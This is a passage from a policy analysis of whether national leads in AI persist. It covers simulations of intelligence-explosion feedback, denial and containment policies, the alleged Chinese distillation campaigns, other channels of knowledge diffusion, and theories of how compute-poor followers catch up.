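| d | How fast the deployment gap closes | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| p | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| m | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| w | How fast the hardware gap closes | 0.10 to 0.37 |

The evidence for these ranges varies widely. Sytsma based d on the spread of smartphones and w on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. The range for m runs from a few tenths of a per cent of world output, roughly the recent level of spending on AI infrastructure, to 10 per cent, a wartime effort. There is no historical evidence for b and q, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one.

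A lead can reinforce itself even when s is negative. With plentiful hardware, this happens if b × q is greater than d times the size of s. If the technology and deployment gaps would each close by 20 per cent a year on their own, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If b and q are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows.

Scarce hardware can hold back the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader earns enough to keep buying more hardware than the follower. If investment is quick and the technology and hardware gaps each close by 20 per cent a year, the lead grows under a wartime effort (m = 0.1) when b is above 0.2. If m is only 0.01, b would have to exceed 3.8, far outside the tested range. This route to a lasting lead therefore needs much heavier reinvestment, or technology that spreads much more slowly.

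### A hundredfold gap in twenty years

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn at random from these ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The outcomes after 20 years fell into two groups, one where the gap closed and one where it kept growing.

| Head start | Gap closes (quick / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap (quick / slow investment) |
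|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 / 24 per cent | 46 / 39 per cent |
| 6 months | 20 / 22 per cent | 53 / 45 per cent |
| 12 months | 21 / 20 per cent | 57 / 46 per cent |
| 24 months | 22 / 20 per cent | 62 / 58 per cent |

In about 20 per cent of the runs the blocs converge, almost regardless of how long the head start lasts. A longer head start mainly widens the gap in runs where the gap grows. The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to become a hundred times as rich in 20 years. In the remaining runs the lead reinforces itself, but much more slowly, and the leader ends up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

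Of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent include an intelligence-explosion term (s is positive), and these take about ten years on average. Nearly all the others depend on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and they take longer. Only two runs reach that gap through deployment and learning alone, partly because wider use tends to cause a hardware shortage.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had become five times as rich. In *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and disrupts its supply chains, which slows the leader's research and hardware growth. In *ecosystem containment*, the follower uses standards, purchasing rules and limits on market access to keep the leader's AI from spreading in other countries. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevents within the 20 years.

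| Follower's policy | With an explosion term | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Medium denial | 6 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Strong denial | 12 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Strong containment | 1 per cent | 19 per cent |

Strong denial that fails to prevent the outcome still delays it, by about 1.3 years in runs with an explosion term and 6.9 years in runs without one. Denial works better when it starts before the leader is five times as rich. Early strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in runs with an explosion term.

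The effect on explosions is weak partly because the intervention is small. Strong denial lowers s by 0.06, but s can be as high as 0.5, so s stays positive in most explosion runs. The 93 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it is based on only about 80 runs.

It also says little about American export controls, which the leader uses against a follower. The strong version would require China to deny computing power to the United States, which designs most of the chips. China's control of rare earths gives it some leverage, but probably not enough to do that.

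### How much depends on one number

The simulation percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities of real events. Every value of s between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, so s was positive in five runs in eight, which gave those runs an explosion term from the start. In the model, a lead always contributes to its own growth when s is positive.

About 78 per cent of the runs with an explosion term reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of those without one. The blocs converged in more than half of the runs without the term. A rough recalculation suggests that if only one run in ten had contained the term, about 13 per cent of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap, instead of about half. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how likely a lasting lead is unless we already know how likely an intelligence explosion is.

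The top of the range for s comes from a short calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.525, rounded down to 0.5

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth of AI software on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to doubling every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, which adds three times the current pace. Sytsma counts half of that increase towards technology in general, a share for which there is some evidence, and assumes without such evidence that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can.

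The next table recalculates the highest value of s for smaller shares. The last two columns show how long a twofold technology lead would take to become a hundredfold one at that value, ignoring the other feedbacks.

| Share that stays with the leader | Highest value of s | Runs with an explosion term | Time if the gap compounds | Time if it widens steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.5 | 63 per cent | 4 years | 8 years |
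| A tenth | 0.21 | 41 per cent | 9 years | 19 years |
| A twentieth | 0.105 | 26 per cent | 18 years | 37 years |

The table includes the last column because the calculation doesn't quite match the model. The calculation shows how much the logarithmic gap would widen each year if the leader's technology grew faster than the follower's. The model instead multiplies s by the gap, so a wider gap widens faster. Compounding may be a reasonable way to describe an intelligence explosion, but its rate needs separate evidence.

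The pace also can't continue for long. With s at 0.5, a twofold lead would become a trillion-fold one in less than eight years, and Forethought thinks software could improve by only about that much before reaching physical limits. The model leaves out these limits, and it doesn't make catching up easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap could end up very large but finite rather than growing forever.

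In the model, the follower also never starts ahead in any of the three areas. In reality, the United States leads in technology and hardware, but may not lead in deployment. Brookings argues that computing power would give the United States the decisive advantage if the contest were only a race to AGI, but that China puts more emphasis on efficient models and putting AI to use. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2 to 30 per cent during 2025, based on data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models. If deployment improves AI as much as the model allows, a lead in deployment could help the follower catch up.

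Other assumptions could push the result either way. In the model, AI can completely replace human workers, and its safety and control never fail. The model also has no explicit trade in goods and services between the blocs, although trade could make both richer or spread the leader's technology. The model is most useful for showing which measurements would help settle the dispute, especially how much of a research speed-up stays with the leader and how much deployment improves the next AI system.

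### From a company's lead to a country's

Which country benefits also depends on which loop is strongest. Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share in it. If it needed robots and factories on a huge scale, China and the Gulf states might play a larger part, because they have strong industry and looser regulation. An early American lead in algorithms could therefore shrink if the slower loops mattered more.

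Even a large lead in algorithms would at first belong to a company. It would become the country's lead only if the state could use it, for example by using the company's best unreleased models for defence, industry or further research. The state may also have to stop the company from selling the advantage to rivals. The think tank CNAS expects commercial incentives to affect both how AI spreads and whether the United States keeps its strategic advantage (*Who Will Make Money on AI?*, 2026).

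Those incentives can conflict with the national interest. Davidson points out that blocking sales abroad would make the United States poorer in the short term, even if it raised the country's share of the world economy later. Several competing companies would find that especially hard to accept. A single company might guard its technology more closely, but it could also use its position to lobby the government or make the government dependent on its services.

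A company would struggle to turn its lead into economic dominance by itself. In one of Davidson's examples, it acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest within nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though it could be faster after a software explosion. Until then, the company would need other people's factories and a government willing to let it grow.

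## What lets following countries catch up?

RAND's simulations assumed that up to a quarter of the speed-up from automated research would stay with the leader. The true share depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader's gains, and it probably differs between algorithms, chip design and synthetic data.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, divides a follower's progress into two parts:

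monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that closes each month because the leader's knowledge spreads. If the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower's own research yields 1, and δ is 10 per cent, the gap settles at 10 points, or five months of the leader's progress. At that gap, the follower also gains 2 points a month (1 + 0.1 × 10). If AI doubles the pace of research on both sides, the gap grows to 20 points, but the follower is still five months behind.

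If only the leader's research doubles in pace, the follower falls seven and a half months behind. If the leak rate δ halves instead, the follower falls ten months behind. With these invented numbers, the leader gains more time by halving the leaks than by doubling its research speed.

### Answers that train a rival's model

Synthetic data are the hardest gain for leading countries to keep to themselves, because any answer a model gives a customer can become a training example for another model. In distillation, a developer puts a large set of questions to a strong model (the teacher), discards the poor answers and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. The developer does not need the teacher's parameters to do this. If the answers include the reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the results.

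The leader may have spent heavily on reinforcement learning before its model could solve a hard problem on the first attempt. The follower pays for one answer and can reuse it, as a former Alibaba engineer explains in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The article carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They translated these with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

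That project started from a large model that Alibaba had already trained, and distillation still requires such a model. Distillation also passes on only the skills that the questions bring out, so the student rarely matches the teacher in every area. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. But developers can improve a student beyond its teacher's level with reinforcement learning, which needs a verifier rather than a teacher.

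### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

The US government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get round the American companies' regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

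Chinese officials had already responded to such complaints in July, at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu. AsiaOne reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

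The larger disagreement is about how much distillation has helped. The advisory calls it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" in remarks quoted by Just Security, an online law and policy forum.

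The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these are weak evidence of how much it improved the models. Five billion tokens would be 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token training set. However, a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, as the Shanghai researchers evidently expected of their 10,750 examples. To measure the effect, a company would have to train the same model with and without the answers from American models.

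The advisory also lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but two on the list, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, came out after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. On the available evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese companies months of work on particular skills, such as coding and reasoning. It is much less likely to explain how they built the underlying models.

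### Papers, open weights, staff and theft

Algorithms spread through more channels than data do, and published papers have been the most important channel. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 17 innovations used in the main training of DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. This count may overstate DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

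In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and March 2025 to try to separate shared progress from methods that only one company has. Improvements shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over three times as efficient each year. That is about the usual estimate for algorithmic progress as a whole, so most of the ordinary gains seem to have reached everyone.

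Some companies still used compute much more efficiently than others. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Not all of that difference comes from secret methods, because Mertens and colleagues also count the effects of good data and teacher models. Efficiency also varied about 40-fold between models after they accounted for the developer and release date, so a company's methods explain only part of the variation.

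Leading companies now publish much less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) concluded that new methods were spreading mainly through people who changed employers. These engineers can also bring knowledge of what failed, which papers rarely include. But when American companies hire from one another, the knowledge stays in the United States, so these moves can shrink a company's lead without shrinking the country's.

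Anyone can study an open-weight model's design, run the model and train it further, though the weights do not reveal the training data or the failed experiments. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so knowledge also flows from follower to leader. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on them. The equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* includes only the flow from leader to follower.

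Theft is the hardest channel to assess because successful thefts can go undetected. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but one case is weak evidence of how common theft is. A thief who copied a leading model's parameters would get its abilities at once, but the copy would soon be outdated unless the thief could also reproduce the work behind it.

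### How long did reasoning models stay secret?

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, in September 2024 but did not publish the training method. Two months later, the Shanghai researchers were already training models on o1's answers. In January 2025, four months after the release, DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model, with a paper explaining how to train a reasoning model.

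If several laboratories can discover a method, it stays secret only until one of them publishes it. DeepSeek may have had some help from OpenAI's answers, but its experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions from a teacher. OpenAI's release had shown that long reasoning was worth pursuing, and a capable team could work out a method for itself. After DeepSeek published its method, every other company could use it too.

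The method was probably secret for longer than four months, since OpenAI must have had it before the release. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that GPT-4 had finished its main training about seven months before its release. A similar delay for the first reasoning models would make the total about eleven months.

Followers can also be slow to copy a published method. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in 2020, but similar models became widely accessible only when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. That study ranks the skills needed to train a large model as the second-greatest obstacle and the discovery of new algorithmic ideas as a lesser one. The secret method spread faster than the published one, perhaps because by 2025 many more companies had the people and chips to use it.

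### A copied chip still needs a factory

Chip designs spread least. Any designer can adopt some of the ideas behind them, such as the switch to shorter numbers, because those ideas are public. But a complete stolen design is much less useful than a stolen model, because engineers fit a design to one factory's process, whereas a model can run on many kinds of chips.

If Huawei obtained the full plans for Nvidia's Rubin chip, its engineers would still have to lay out the chip again, because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses a less advanced process than TSMC. The new version would probably be larger, slower or more power-hungry, and Huawei would still be short of high-bandwidth memory.

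Following countries can also smuggle, buy or rent finished American chips. This gives them computing power but not the knowledge to make the next generation of chips. Rhodium Group considers smuggling, renting and distillation partial solutions that new American rules could undermine. In its view, China's ability to compete with American computing power depends on building a complete chip supply chain at home.

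The AI tools for chip design should spread more easily than the chips. A Chinese company can use an open-weight model to write and test circuit code, though it lacks Nvidia's or Google's private records of past designs. Gains from the chip-production loop spread least, because they take the form of machines and factories.

### Old abilities get cheaper while new ones appear

Even if every improvement in algorithms and chips reached everyone at once, following countries would not necessarily catch up. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better model than before.

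Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a model and a follower spends $10 million. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the follower can build what only the leader could build before. But the leader can now build a model that would have cost $1 billion, so it still reaches new abilities first.

The basic argument assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that each company uses only models it has trained. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some methods private, which widens the gap. Released models narrow it by giving followers abilities they could not have afforded to develop.

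Evidence since 2023 supports both effects. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed and fairly low score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the best model's performance at the start of their data and 88 per cent at the end. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. However, the best early model in their data is Meta's Llama 2, when GPT-4 was already available and more capable. They therefore probably overstate how much compute had to grow to advance the frontier. The data also end too early to show much about reasoning models.

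### Do small budgets catch up with large ones?

Following countries can catch up if extra compute eventually improves models very little. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader that multiplies its training spending by about 3.6 every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, which together make each dollar go 3.9 times as far every year.

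They measure performance by how badly a model predicts text. The error has a floor that no amount of compute can remove, and the part above the floor is

avoidable error = 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

where C is effective compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable error that remains. The table applies their formula.

| Years after equal budgets | Leader's compute relative to the meek developer's | Difference in error |
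|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though its advantage in compute keeps growing. The last row is only an illustration, since the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on one model. The timing also depends heavily on the exponent, and with an older estimate the peak comes after about ten years.

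The argument depends on all models learning to predict the same kind of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models skills that are rare or absent in that text. Their evidence was mixed. Cheap models had moved closer to the best ones on a common test, but the gap looked constant or growing when they compared models by size.

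*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same research group, shows that whether followers catch up depends on the measure used. The gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, but it persists on a measure without one unless that measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

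For example, suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of the steps in a task and the follower's in 1 per cent. They complete a ten-step task without a mistake 99 and 90 per cent of the time. If both become ten times as reliable, their success rates rise to 99.9 and 99 per cent, and the gap almost closes. The longest task that a model completes half the time is

number of steps = log(0.5) ÷ log(1 − error rate)

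which rises from 693 to about 6,930 steps for the leader and from 69 to 693 for the follower. The leader can still handle tasks ten times as long.

This helps to explain why measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree. On tests scored as percentages, the gap has shrunk to a few per cent, as expected from diminishing returns. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no upper limit, it has not clearly narrowed since early 2025. Measured by task length, the lag may be longer still. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025 roughly matched the task length of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then nine months old. This is only one comparison, but task length is probably the better guide to the algorithm loop, because research projects are long and one undetected mistake can ruin them.

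The leader's 8-point lead on the index corresponds to about 3.4 times the effective compute, but the difference in spending is much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If all of them used compute equally well, a tenfold difference in training compute would produce a gap of about 15 points. Efficient engineering and distillation may explain why the gap is only 8 points, though Chinese companies may also look stronger than they are because their models do better on public tests than on private ones.

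The two theories therefore fit different kinds of work. Followers can expect to catch up on tasks where a certain level of performance is good enough, and limits on their chips only delay them. Fogelson and colleagues add that secrecy slows catching up but does not stop it as long as some progress is shared, and they warn that the leader may pull further ahead before the gap closes. A lead in compute can last where longer or harder work always has more value.

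### What would slow the followers down?

A leader could keep its strongest models to itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. One interviewee thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from an unreleased one, partly to prevent rivals from copying the original. Followers could then distil only the weaker models. But a company that holds back its best product gives up revenue it needs to pay for chips.

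Closed publication can also slow the leader. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found that innovation contests produced about 2.3 times as many new records in phases when participants could see the best solutions as in phases when they could not. Contests are much simpler than AI research, but secrecy could slow AI research too, since American companies that hide their methods from China usually also hide them from one another. Secrecy benefits the leader only if it slows the follower more.

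Tighter security would work best against distillation and theft. The September advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as such defences improve, according to Axios. But honest customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. These defences also wouldn't stop independent discovery, which was enough to end the secrecy around reasoning models.

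Followers would have more trouble with methods that help only at large scale. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips might fully understand such a method and still gain little from it. This is the only one of these obstacles that would remain if the leader published everything it knew.
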